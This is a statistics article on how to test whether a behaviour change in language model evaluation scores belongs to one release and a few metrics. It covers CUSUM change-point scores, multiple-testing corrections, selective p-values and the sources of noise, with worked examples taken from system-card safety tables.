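# Error control when a behaviour shift is traced to one model release and a few metrics after looking at the data

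## Why choosing the release and the metrics from the data misleads ordinary tests

Language model developers and outside researchers score each new release on a suite of tests, which might measure how often the model refuses a harmful request, agrees with a mistaken user or gets a fact wrong. When scores differ between releases, an analyst often looks for the release where the difference begins and the behaviours it seems to affect, then runs a significance test on the same scores. The significance test's error rate holds when the analyst chose the comparison before seeing any scores. When the scores suggested the comparison, false findings can be many times more common. Change-point analysis (locating the time at which the distribution of a series changes), selective inference (correcting for questions chosen after looking at the data) and multiple testing (limiting errors across many tests)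 each address part of this problem.

### The table of scores

The data form a table with D rows and N columns. Each row is a metric, meaning one scored behaviour such as a refusal rate, and each column is a release, in date order. An entry is usually an average over the many prompts or tasks, called items, that make up the metric.

Tables like this are now cheap to produce. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, describes fixed sets of prompts that one person can rerun on every release. The tests that need no coding agent have a median cost of three cents per model. Developers also publish tables in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update. Each score is the share of responses that did not break the company's content policy, measured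 on difficult prompts. The table leaves out GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model released on the same day and covered in the same card.

| Metric | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.901 | 0.913 | 0.959 | 0.967 | 0.959 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.906 |
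| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| Self-harm | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Sexual, minors | 0.872 | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 |

The May update stands out because gore rises by 19 points, sexual content by 15 and sexual content involving minors by 16, while no other row moves by more than five. An analyst who writes that the May update improved the model on gore and sexual content has picked one of four boundaries and three of eight rows. Eight rows have 255 non-empty groups, so there were 1,020 such statements to choose from across the four boundaries. The differences are large and may well be real, but an ordinary test of those three rows at that boundary does not correct for the other 1,019 possible statements.

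Scores change even when the model does not, because replies vary and each metric uses a limited number of items. The hate scores of 1.000, 0.982 and 0.965 match zero, one and two failures on 57 prompts. If the test used 57 prompts, a single reply changes the score by about 0.018. The size of a difference alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the model changed. OpenAI calls Sol's fall from 0.970 to 0.914 on sexual content statistically significant, yet reports no significant difference on its separate tests for users under 18, where the score for age-restricted goods and activities rose from 0.725 to 0.865. It gives no p-values for these results and reports no adjustment for the number of metrics.

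### What changed, when, and in which metrics

The statement about the May update combines three claims: that something changed, that it changed at this release, and that it changed in these metrics. Evidence for the statement has to support all three.

The claim that something changed is wrong if every metric had the same distribution at every release. The error is a false alarm.

The claim about the release can be wrong even when a change did occur. Suppose that refusals fell at release 7, but release 6 also scored low by chance. An analyst who names release 6 has detected a real change but dated it incorrectly. A shift may also be gradual. Parikh measured how much adding "right?" to a question changed a model's agreement, and the effect went from +4 percentage points to −28 across generations of GPT models. If that drift was spread over several releases, no single boundary is the correct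 answer.

The metric set is the group of metrics said to have changed. The claim about the metrics is wrong if this set includes any metric that did not change. Leaving out a metric that did change is also a failure, but it is a loss of sensitivity rather than a false finding.

Controlling one of these errors does not control the others. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARM*, observe that most methods for testing detected changes control errors over time, across alarms or dates, but do not establish which coordinates (here, metrics) were responsible. For example, an analyst may have strong evidence that release 7 differs from release 6 but almost none that politeness changed.

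Narrowing can also take several rounds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports on monitorability, the extent to which a second model can infer safety-relevant behaviour from the first model's written reasoning. The average over 13 evaluations was somewhat lower than for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI traced substantial falls to two groups of test environments, and in one group to a single environment out of three. Staff then read individual cases and concluded that much of the drop in that environment probably came from a mismatch between two graders. So even when analysts correctly identify the release and the metric where a score changed, the change can come from the measurement.

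### Tests, errors and confidence sets

A null hypothesis is the statement that a test could reject, here usually that nothing changed. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. An analyst who rejects whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less will reject a true null hypothesis, which is called a false positive, 5% of the time. In simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI found a statistically significant fall from 0.967 for the June update to 0.901 for Sol, but it found no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model online. The fall could be a false positive, or a real shift that shows up only under deliberately hard conditions, and OpenAI said it would investigate.

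When analysts run many tests, they count errors in two main ways. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding across all the tests. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported findings that are false, counted as zero when nothing is reported. Holding the family-wise rate at 10% means that at least nine analyses in ten contain no false findings. Holding the FDR at 10% is less strict, and a list of thirty reported metrics may well include three that did not change. If no metric changed, every finding is false and the two rates are equal.

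The natural way to report the date of a change is as a confidence set, such as "release 6, 7 or 8". A 95% confidence set comes from a procedure whose sets contain the true change point in 95% of uses.

These rates apply to a fixed record, where the analyst has all N columns and analyses them once. In monitoring, each release adds a column and the analyst tests again. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time, and a monitor that runs long enough is certain to produce one. Designers of monitoring rules often control the average run length instead, which is the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing changes. With an independent 5% test at every release, the average run length is 20 releases.

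### The CUSUM score

Comparing each release only with its neighbour wastes data if a shift persists. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) score compares everything before a candidate boundary with everything after it. Write $x_{j,u}$ for the score of metric $j$ at release $u$. In the form that Umezu and Takeuchi (2017), in *Selective Inference for Change Point Detection in Multi-dimensional Sequences*, use, the score for a boundary just after release $t$ is

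$$S_j(t)=\sqrt{\frac{t(N-t)}{N}}\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{u=1}^{t}x_{j,u}-\frac{1}{N-t}\sum_{u=t+1}^{N}x_{j,u}\right).$$

The term in brackets is the mean before the boundary minus the mean after it. The square root makes scores at different boundaries comparable, because if the entries are independent with standard deviation σ, $S_j(t)$ also has standard deviation σ at every $t$. With normal noise and a boundary fixed in advance, the analyst can divide the score by σ and compare its absolute value with the usual 1.96.

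With 12 releases, the square root is 1.73 for a boundary in the middle and 0.96 for one that separates the newest release from the rest. A shift of two standard deviations therefore gives a score of about 3.5σ in the middle of the record and 1.9σ at the newest release.

To estimate a change point, the analyst takes the $t$ at which the score is largest in absolute value. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, explain that this maximum has a different distribution from the score at a fixed boundary, so it needs a higher threshold. The Bonferroni correction, a simple and safe choice, divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.84 for one metric and 11 boundaries. This is stricter than necessary because scores at neighbouring boundaries share most of their data. Simulating records without a change gives a lower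 threshold that still holds the error rate at 5%.

Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz also simulated series of 10,000 points and found false alarms heavily concentrated near the beginning and the end. This is a problem for anyone testing models, because the release under suspicion is usually the newest. Its data come at the end of the record, where false alarms are most likely and real shifts are hardest to detect.

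With D metrics, the analyst has to combine D scores at each boundary before choosing a boundary. Taking the largest score suits a change in one metric, adding the K largest suits a change in K metrics, and adding all of them suits a change in every metric. Umezu and Takeuchi point out that choosing the metrics and choosing the boundary each introduce a selection bias, and that a valid test has to correct for both.

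### Twenty metrics and twelve releases

Suppose a suite has 20 metrics, 12 releases have come out, and no behaviour has changed. Comparing each release with the next on every metric takes 20 × 11 = 220 tests. At the 5% level, the analyst should expect 11 false positives.

That average holds however strongly the comparisons depend on one another. The probability of at least one false positive does depend on this, but it is close to 1 if the metrics are independent. The comparisons of release 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on up to 11 with 12 have no release in common, so their 120 tests are then independent and alone produce at least one false positive with probability 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8%.

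The false positives also tend to form patterns that look meaningful. A release that scores low by chance creates an apparent fall followed by an apparent recovery. False positives can also cluster across metrics. On average, one metric in 20 crosses the 5% line at a given boundary, but analysts tend to report the boundaries where unusually many do. Even if the metrics are independent, the chance that three or more appear to shift at the same boundary somewhere in the table is above 37%. So in more than a third of tables where nothing changed, an analyst could report that one release changed three or more behaviours. Metrics that share prompts or a grader tend to move together, which makes the clusters larger.

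A Bonferroni correction for all 220 comparisons lowers the p-value cut-off to 0.05/220, about 0.00023, and raises the two-sided threshold from 1.96 to about 3.69 standard errors. For a metric with a pass rate near 90%, measured on 300 separate items per release, the smallest significant difference grows from about 4.8 percentage points to 9.0. Some analysts correct only for the 20 metrics at the release they picked, which gives a threshold of 3.02 standard errors. This ignores the search over release boundaries, so 0.55 false positives are still expected across all 220 comparisons.

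Searching over longer windows adds more comparisons. *Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection Algorithms* (Hyun, Lin and colleagues, 2018) defines a CUSUM score for any stretch of a series, with a start, a split and an end. Twelve releases allow 286 such combinations for each metric and 5,720 for the whole table, and Bonferroni then requires about 4.45 standard errors. Because most of these windows overlap, the wider search raises the necessary threshold by less than Bonferroni implies, but it still raises it. An analyst who tries "the last three releases against the four before" and then another grouping also increases the chance of a false positive, even without counting the comparisons.

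### How badly the chosen comparison misleads

Hyun and colleagues give an example where the right answer is known independently. They ran a change-point algorithm on measurements of DNA copy number along one chromosome, and it returned two locations. Karyotyping, an examination of the chromosomes themselves, confirmed only one of them. An ordinary t-test at the false location gave a p-value of 0.0005. Two tests that accounted for the algorithm's choice gave 0.050 and 0.027, and neither is significant at the 5% level after correcting for having tested two locations. *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* (2019) reports a similar pattern in simulated series of 2,000 points with a constant mean. Ordinary z-tests at the estimated change points did not control their error rate, but tests that accounted for the estimation did.

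Choosing the release from the data can also inflate the estimated size of the shift. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated a change of half a standard deviation in the middle of 100 observations, which their test detected about half the time. The estimated change was 62% too large on average. With 400 observations, the excess fell to 7.4%. A table of a dozen releases may well be closer to the 100-observation setting, so a smaller effect in a follow-up does not prove that the behaviour has partly recovered.

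Testing many metrics without correction also inflates the error rate, even when the release is fixed in advance. Peng and colleagues simulated records in which two metrics changed, then tested all metrics at the estimated change point at a nominal 10% level. Among the unchanged metrics, the family-wise error rate was 33% with 5 metrics in total, 67% with 10, 89% with 20 and 99% with 40. They attributed this to the choice of change point. But at a change point fixed in advance, independent 10% tests of the 3, 8, 18 and 38 unchanged metrics would give 27%, 57%, 85% and 98%, so most of the error in this experiment comes from the number of uncorrected tests.

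*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues, against the common view, that data can test a hypothesis they suggested if the result of the later test is independent of the result that prompted it. This is correct, so an analyst can apply an ordinary test at the chosen release to any metric whose noise did not influence the choice, provided the analyst accounts for the number of such metrics. The argument does not cover the metric whose jump drew attention to the release. Testing that metric on the same data repeats the observation that prompted the test, which *ART* (2025), like much of the field, calls "double dipping".

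### Ways to correct for the choice

An analyst can condition on the choice, cover every choice that was possible, or test on new data.

Conditioning means comparing the observed difference only with data sets that would have led to the same release and metrics. The resulting probability is called a selective p-value. To compute it, the analyst needs an exact description of the selection event, meaning everything about the data that led to this test. This description can be obtained if an algorithm made the selection, but usually not if someone noticed an odd number on a dashboard.

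Covering every possible choice doesn't require knowing how the analyst chose. If all the intervals an analyst might have reported are correct together 95% of the time, the one actually reported is correct at least that often, however it was picked. The Bonferroni correction works this way, and so does closed testing, which covers every possible group of metrics. The drawback is wider intervals. Zrnic and Fithian (2022), in *Locally Simultaneous Inference*, compare the approaches for estimating the larger of two noisy means. Intervals that cover both choices have a constant width. Conditional intervals are almost as short as ordinary ones when the winner is obvious, but can become very long when the two are nearly tied. Zrnic and Fithian propose covering only the choices that were plausible given the data. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) also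 argues against conditioning on theoretical grounds, because every conditional method has an unconditional counterpart that rejects at least as much.

Testing on new data removes the problem, because the new scores played no part in choosing the release or the metrics. When the data are limited, the analyst has to split them, and *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) notes that this leaves less data both for finding the shift and for testing it. *Exact Selective Inference with Randomization* (2022) reports narrower intervals from a conditional method than from two forms of splitting. Language models are unusually well suited to testing on new data, since an analyst can hold back some items or collect more replies at the prices Parikh quotes. But collecting more replies from the old release requires it to be still available and unchanged. Parikh warns that providers update models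 and serving settings without notice, so a new sample from last spring's release may come from a different system than the original scores did.

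## What scores from successive releases look like as statistical data

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, had 40 model configurations answer every question twice to measure how much scores differ when the model stays the same. On questions about self-interest, which test whether a model turns down resources its task does not need, the two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. An analyst needs to know the usual size and the sources of such differences before attributing a difference to a release.

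### Where the noise comes from

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of items and a part from the variation in a model's replies. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the model passes item $i$, and $p$ for the average of these probabilities. With one response per item, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is

$$p(1-p)=\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\mathrm{E}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right].$$

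The first term on the right is item noise and the second is response noise. For the average over $n$ unrelated items, all three terms shrink by a factor of $n$.

The variance behind a score of 80% can come from the items or from the model's responses. If the model always passes 80% of the items and always fails the rest, all of the variance is item noise, and every rerun returns exactly 80%. If it passes each item with probability 0.8, all of the variance is response noise. Real tests fall between these extremes. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the US standards institute's work on evaluation statistics, compares two sets of reasoning tasks on which models averaged about 83%. Results on questions about small tables varied less when a question was repeated, but more from question to question, than results on questions about formal logic.

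Collecting several responses per item reduces response noise but not item noise. Setting the sampling temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) to zero is a less reliable way to reduce response noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites an experiment in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine points at temperature zero.

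A suite also has fewer independent items than its total if several items are versions of the same question. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, used six paraphrases of each, and counted the question rather than the paraphrase as the independent unit. If answers to paraphrases of the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 180 prompts would carry as much information as about 51 unrelated ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives standard-error formulas for such clusters.

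The grader, usually another language model, also makes errors. Kaplan's grader labelled 600 replies twice and gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons. Messing had three graders judge 141 responses to safety prompts and found that differences between graders, including how they reacted to particular items and prompt wordings, made up 73% of the variance of the average score. These results are compatible because Kaplan measured how consistently one grader repeats its labels, while Messing measured how much several graders disagree. If one strict grader scores every release, its strictness cancels out of the comparison, unless it cannot detect the behaviour that changed. If the developer replaces the grader between two releases, the difference between the graders remains in the comparison, and adding items does not reduce it.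 In Messing's safety and ideology examples, standard errors that ignored graders and prompt wording were 53% to 70% too small.

Training adds variation too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed that sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the data. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 items, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst was larger than any effect of data or training method they had been trying to interpret. The usual error bar of ±3.4 points covers only the choice of items, so it does not include this variation between training runs.

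Other repeated training runs vary by different amounts. Kaplan's repeated fine-tunes scored within about a point of each other on self-interest. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports standard deviations between seeds of 0.012 to 0.076 for a score of political agreement, depending on the model and the training method. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on five models trained for each combination of base model and data set. Their harmfulness scores varied with the seed even at temperature zero, and in some cases varied substantially at a more realistic 0.7. An analyst therefore cannot use a figure for training variation from another metric or developer.

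### Two releases on the same items

When two releases answer the same items, a hard item tends to lower both scores and an easy one tends to raise both. If $A$ and $B$ are the results of the two releases on one item, the variance of the difference between their averages is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A-\bar B)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}.$$

The two models' responses are independent once the item is fixed, so the covariance between their scores comes entirely from the items. The more similar the pattern of item difficulty is for the two releases, the smaller the variance of the difference between their scores.

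Suppose a score falls from 83% to 77% on 500 items. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{(0.83\times0.17+0.77\times0.23)/500}$, or 2.5 points. The 6-point fall would then be about 2.4 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.017.

Allowing for the shared items makes the evidence stronger. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's results, which is half what it would be if the two models' results were independent. The standard error then drops to 1.8 points, and the fall becomes about 3.4 standard errors. Wang explains the lower variance with a beta distribution for the pass probabilities $p_i$, under which items and responses each contribute half of one model's variance. Two similar models share the item variation, so it cancels in the difference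 and only the response variation from each model remains.

The same calculation can be done with counts, because only items on which the releases disagree affect the difference. If the scores were independent, the releases would disagree on about 160 of the 500 items. Wang's rule implies about 80, for example 55 that only the old release passed and 25 that only the new one passed. The McNemar test uses these two numbers. If nothing changed, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, so a 55 to 25 split is as likely as 55 heads in 80 tosses of a fair coin. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses this test to mark significant changes. Outsiders who see only the published averages cannot run the test and have to use the formula for independent scores, which usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference.

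Combining pairing with repeated responses can make a test much more sensitive. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest significant difference at 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and many responses per item. Wang used tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain may be different for behaviours such as flattery or refusal.

When releases are scored on the same items, all the entries in a row of the table are correlated, including those of releases far apart. If each pair of entries has correlation ρ, their shared part cancels out of the CUSUM score, so the score's standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$ instead of the σ it would be if the entries were independent. With ρ = 0.5, assuming independence overstates this standard deviation by about 40%. Selective tests take the covariance of the entries as an input, so an error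 in it also affects their p-values.

### Why related metrics move together

In OpenAI's August table, the scores for sexual content and for sexual content involving minors moved in the same direction at all four release boundaries, with a correlation of 0.97 over the five releases. Metrics can move together because they share items or a grader, or because a change in training affects several behaviours. A single unlucky run worsened two metrics for the weakest of the three models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained. That model scored 36% on logic, while the other two scored 54% and 56%, and it left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the others.

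A change in general ability moves scores on many tests in the same direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a statistical model to combine several mathematics benchmarks into one ability value, θ, for each release. The log-odds of a correct answer to question $j$ are $a_j(\theta-b_j)$, where $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When θ rises, so does the expected score on every benchmark.

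This limits how much a cluster of changes proves. If K metrics each have noise of standard deviation σ and the noise in every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance $\sigma^2\left(1+(K-1)\rho\right)/K$. For three metrics, the standard deviation of the average is 0.58σ if ρ = 0 and 0.97σ if ρ = 0.9, so three highly correlated metrics falling together are hardly more convincing than one falling alone. Five releases are too few to distinguish correlated noise from real changes shared by the metrics.

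### Two null hypotheses for the same difference

A test that uses only item and response noise checks whether the two releases would score the same on this item bank. NIST calls performance on these specific items benchmark accuracy, and performance on the wider population of similar items generalized accuracy. The choice of items is not a source of error for benchmark accuracy, so the figure of 2.4 standard errors understates the evidence of a difference in it. NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

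New releases rarely satisfy this null hypothesis exactly, because training changes the model, and a large enough test will detect the change. Even changing only the training seed can be enough. When Wang compared models that differed only in seed, more pairs differed significantly on one question-answering test than expected under the null hypothesis, but fewer did on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

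An analyst can instead test whether the two releases differ by no more than releases ordinarily do. Suppose that the true score of each release varies around its usual level with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two releases then has a standard deviation of 3√2, or 4.2 points, before any measurement noise. Adding the noise from the 500 items gives

$$\sqrt{2\times3^2+2.5^2}\approx4.9\ \text{points}.$$

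The 6-point fall is now about 1.2 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.22. Pairing raises it to only 1.3 standard errors, and an unlimited number of items would raise it to only 1.4.

The appropriate null hypothesis depends on the claim. To say that the new release refuses less often than the old one, an analyst only needs to reject the hypothesis that their refusal rates are equal. Saying that something unusual happened at this release requires rejecting the hypothesis that the shift is within the ordinary variation between releases. A developer may still want to fix a harmful shift even if its size is ordinary. An analyst who searches a long record and allows only for item and response noise will find a "change point" almost every time, because ordinary variation between releases is enough to produce one.

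The second test needs an estimate of ordinary variation, which is imprecise when the record is short. If 12 releases vary normally around a constant level and their estimated standard deviation is 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 2.1 to 5.1. The 6-point fall could then be between 0.8 and 1.5 standard errors. Including the suspected release inflates the estimate if the shift is real, while leaving it out because it looks odd makes the remaining releases seem too stable. Repeated training runs avoid this problem, but outsiders can't do them for a commercial model, and they measure only accidental variation, not the effects of deliberate changes between releases.

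### The record of releases

The textbook model for a change point has a long stretch with one constant mean, followed by a jump to another long stretch with a different one. The data in OpenAI's August card are far from this. Its tables cover 26 safety and health metrics for six models, and 16 of the 156 cells are empty. Sol and Luna share a release date, so there are D = 26 metrics and only N = 5 successive releases. Eleven of the metrics lack a score for at least one of the five releases.

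Missing scores make it harder to trace a change to one release. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, the score rose from 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant to 54.0 for Sol. The card has no scores for the May and June updates in between, so the improvement could have come from any of three releases.

Combining several system cards gives a longer record but mixes different measurements. Together, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026), the GPT-5.5 Instant card (May) and the August card report up to three scores for the same release on nominally the same metric.

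| Metric | GPT-5.3 Instant, March card | GPT-5.3 Instant, May card | GPT-5.3 Instant, August card | GPT-5.5 Instant, May card | GPT-5.5 Instant, August card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.926 | 0.925 | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.913 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.921 | 0.927 | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Extremism | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 0.868 | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
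| Self-harm | 0.895 | 0.884 | 0.846 | 0.878 | 0.844 |
| Gore | 0.781 | 0.867 | 0.812 | 0.703 | 0.604 |
| Sexual | 0.866 | 0.857 | 0.888 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| Sexual, minors | none | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.810 | 0.829 |

Between the May and August cards, the scores of these two releases changed by 4.6 points on average. Successive releases within the August card differ by 4.4 points on average over the same eight metrics. Rescoring an old release therefore changed the numbers about as much as moving to a new one. The largest revision in the three cards is for GPT-5.1 Instant, whose score on nonviolent illicit behaviour rose from 0.656 in March to 0.907 in May.

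The hate scores show how comparing results across cards can create a false change point. GPT-5.5 Instant's score in the August card is 13 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant's score in the March card. But the May card, which includes both models, shows a fall of 8 points between them, and the August card shows no change. OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests in May. In the August card, it warns that policies, graders and data sets evolve, and that readers generally should not compare scores across cards. It also scores the latest versions of earlier models, so the model itself may have changed between cards.

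Results from HealthBench, a broader set of health conversations, suggest that a model's responses can differ between tests, as well as the scoring. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 54.1% in March and, before a new adjustment for length, 47.9% in May. OpenAI had updated its implementation of the test, but the average response was also about a fifth shorter. In September, OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, because of a misconfiguration, and updated some of its alignment tests.

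Test settings affect scores as much as graders and items do. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. The model's self-interest score was about the same as after training on correct advice alone when it reasoned before answering, but 30 points lower with reasoning switched off. A developer who changed the reasoning setting between two releases could create or hide a large shift without any retraining.

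Each release is also meant to change the model, so a steady trend is at least as plausible as a constant level. Epoch AI found that separate linear trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models best described three of its four capability measures. Suppose a metric rises by 0.3σ at each of 12 releases. A rise that small is very hard to detect between consecutive releases, but the expected size of the CUSUM score in the middle of the record is 3.1σ, above the Bonferroni threshold of 2.84σ for one metric. The analyst would probably be right to reject the hypothesis of no change, but would then wrongly attribute a gradual drift to a single release.

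### A stream of responses from one version

Monitoring one supposedly fixed version produces data much closer to the textbook model. A developer or customer can send the same prompts every day and collect thousands of responses. As long as nobody alters the system, the distribution of scores may be constant, so the hypothesis of no change can be exactly true. The long record also gives a good estimate of the noise. With 5,000 independent responses before a suspected change and 5,000 after it, a fall from 83% to 77% is 7.5 standard errors. A record of releases cannot grow this way because it gains a column only when the developer ships a model.

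A stream of scores still needs checking. Kaplan's scores for an unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, so moving to another server could look like a change in the model. If the prompts come from real users, the mix of requests may change even if the model doesn't. The provider may also have updated the model without notice, as Parikh warns.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran each of 25 prompts three to five times on several Claude models. One database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test, then failed a test for safe encoding the next day, which they took as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. If a prompt passes 80% of the time, a pass is followed by a failure in 16% of pairs of runs, so a single failure on the second day is weak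 evidence of a change. Several hundred responses to the same prompt on each day would show whether its pass rate had moved.

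## Testing a change where the algorithm found it

When an algorithm picks the release and the metrics, an analyst can work out exactly which other data sets would have led to the same choice. Conditional selective inference uses those data sets to calculate a selective p-value.

### The larger of two differences

Suppose a new release differs from the old one by 2.2 standard errors on metric A and by 1.9 on metric B. The two differences are independent and follow normal distributions, and the analyst tests A because its difference is larger. The ordinary p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable $Z$ lies at least 2.2 from zero, which is 0.028. But the analyst would have tested B if A's difference had been below 1.9, so only values above 1.9 belong in the comparison:

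$$\frac{P(|Z|\ge 2.2)}{P(|Z|\ge 1.9)}=\frac{0.0278}{0.0574}\approx 0.48.$$

Nearly half of the unchanged metrics that exceed 1.9 also exceed 2.2, so the result is no evidence that A changed. The calculation holds B's difference fixed at 1.9, so it is correct whether or not B changed.

If B's difference had been 0.5, the selective p-value for A would have been 0.0278/0.617, or 0.045. The Bonferroni correction gives 0.056 in both cases. Conditioning therefore gives a slightly smaller p-value than Bonferroni when one metric clearly stands out, but a much larger one when two are nearly tied.

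The data still provide fair evidence that something changed. If neither metric had changed, the squares of the two differences would add up to the observed 8.45 or more only 1.5% of the time. The selective test cannot use this evidence because it is conditional on A's difference having exceeded 1.9.

### From two metrics to a whole table

The general method follows the same steps. It treats all the scores in the table as one vector $x$, drawn from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and known covariance matrix $V$. The difference tested is a weighted sum of the scores, $z=\eta^\top x$. For example, if the test compares three releases before a boundary with three after it on one metric, the weights in $\eta$ are 1/3 for the earlier releases, −1/3 for the later ones and zero elsewhere. The null hypothesis is that the same weighted sum of the true means, $\eta^\top\mu$, is zero.

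The analyst then splits the data into the tested difference and everything else:

$$x=a+bz,\qquad b=\frac{V\eta}{\eta^\top V\eta}.$$

The remainder $a$ is independent of $z$, so the analyst can hold $a$ at its observed value and let only $z$ vary. In the example with two metrics, $a$ is B's difference. With $a$ fixed, the possible tables lie on a single line. If the entries are independent, moving along this line raises the scores on one side of the boundary, lowers those on the other and leaves the rest of the table unchanged.

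The next step is to find the set $\mathcal Z$ of all values of $z$ for which the algorithm would again have selected this release and this metric. Under the null hypothesis, $z$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\eta^\top V\eta$. Given the selection, it has a truncated normal distribution, which is the normal curve with everything outside $\mathcal Z$ removed and the rest scaled up to a total probability of one. The selective p-value is

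$$p=P\left(|z|\ge|z_{\text{obs}}|\;\middle|\;z\in\mathcal Z\right).$$

*Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* illustrates $\mathcal Z$ with a simulated series. The algorithm found a change at the 100th point, where the means on the two sides differed by −1. It still found this change point when the difference was changed to −2, but not when it was changed to 0. The set $\mathcal Z$ contained every difference of at least 0.2 in either direction.

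A record of three releases and one metric is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1, and the CUSUM scores are 2.0 for the boundary after the first release and 2.5 for the boundary after the second. The algorithm picks the second boundary. The two scores have correlation 0.5, so with the rest of the data held fixed, the first score equals $0.75+0.5z$, where $z$ is the second. The algorithm picks the second boundary whenever $|z|$ is larger than $|0.75+0.5z|$, which happens if $z$ is above 1.5 or below −0.5. The ordinary p-value is 0.012, and the selective one is

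$$\frac{P(|Z|\ge2.5)}{P(Z\ge1.5)+P(Z\le-0.5)}=\frac{0.0124}{0.0668+0.3085}\approx0.033.$$

### The cost of conditioning on too much

For a real algorithm, $\mathcal Z$ can be hard to find. Hyun and colleagues made this easier for binary segmentation by conditioning on the direction of the change as well as its location. Binary segmentation finds change points one at a time by splitting the series where the CUSUM score is largest. With the direction included, linear inequalities describe the selection event completely. The score at the chosen boundary must be larger than both the score and its negative at every other boundary. One change point in 12 releases requires 20 such inequalities.

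Linear inequalities enclose a polyhedron, and a straight line passes through a polyhedron in a single interval. This is the idea behind the polyhedral lemma, which gives formulas for the interval's end points, $l$ and $u$. For a test in the direction of the observed change, the p-value is then

$$p=\frac{\Phi(u/s)-\Phi(z_{\text{obs}}/s)}{\Phi(u/s)-\Phi(l/s)},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of $z$ and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

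In the example with three releases, conditioning on the direction leaves only the values above 1.5, which raises the p-value from 0.033 to 0.0062/0.0668, or 0.093. Both tests have a correct error rate, but only the one with fewer conditions rejects at the 5% level. Statisticians call this unnecessary restriction over-conditioning.

Binary segmentation adds another condition, the order in which the algorithm finds its change points. *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* removes the conditions on order and direction by finding the interval for each combination of the two that occurs along the line and joining the intervals. In a simulated series with 19 estimated change points, this produced five more true findings and no additional false ones. The paper also describes a test that conditions on one change point, ignores where the others fall, and compares the means in two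 windows of fixed length, one on each side.

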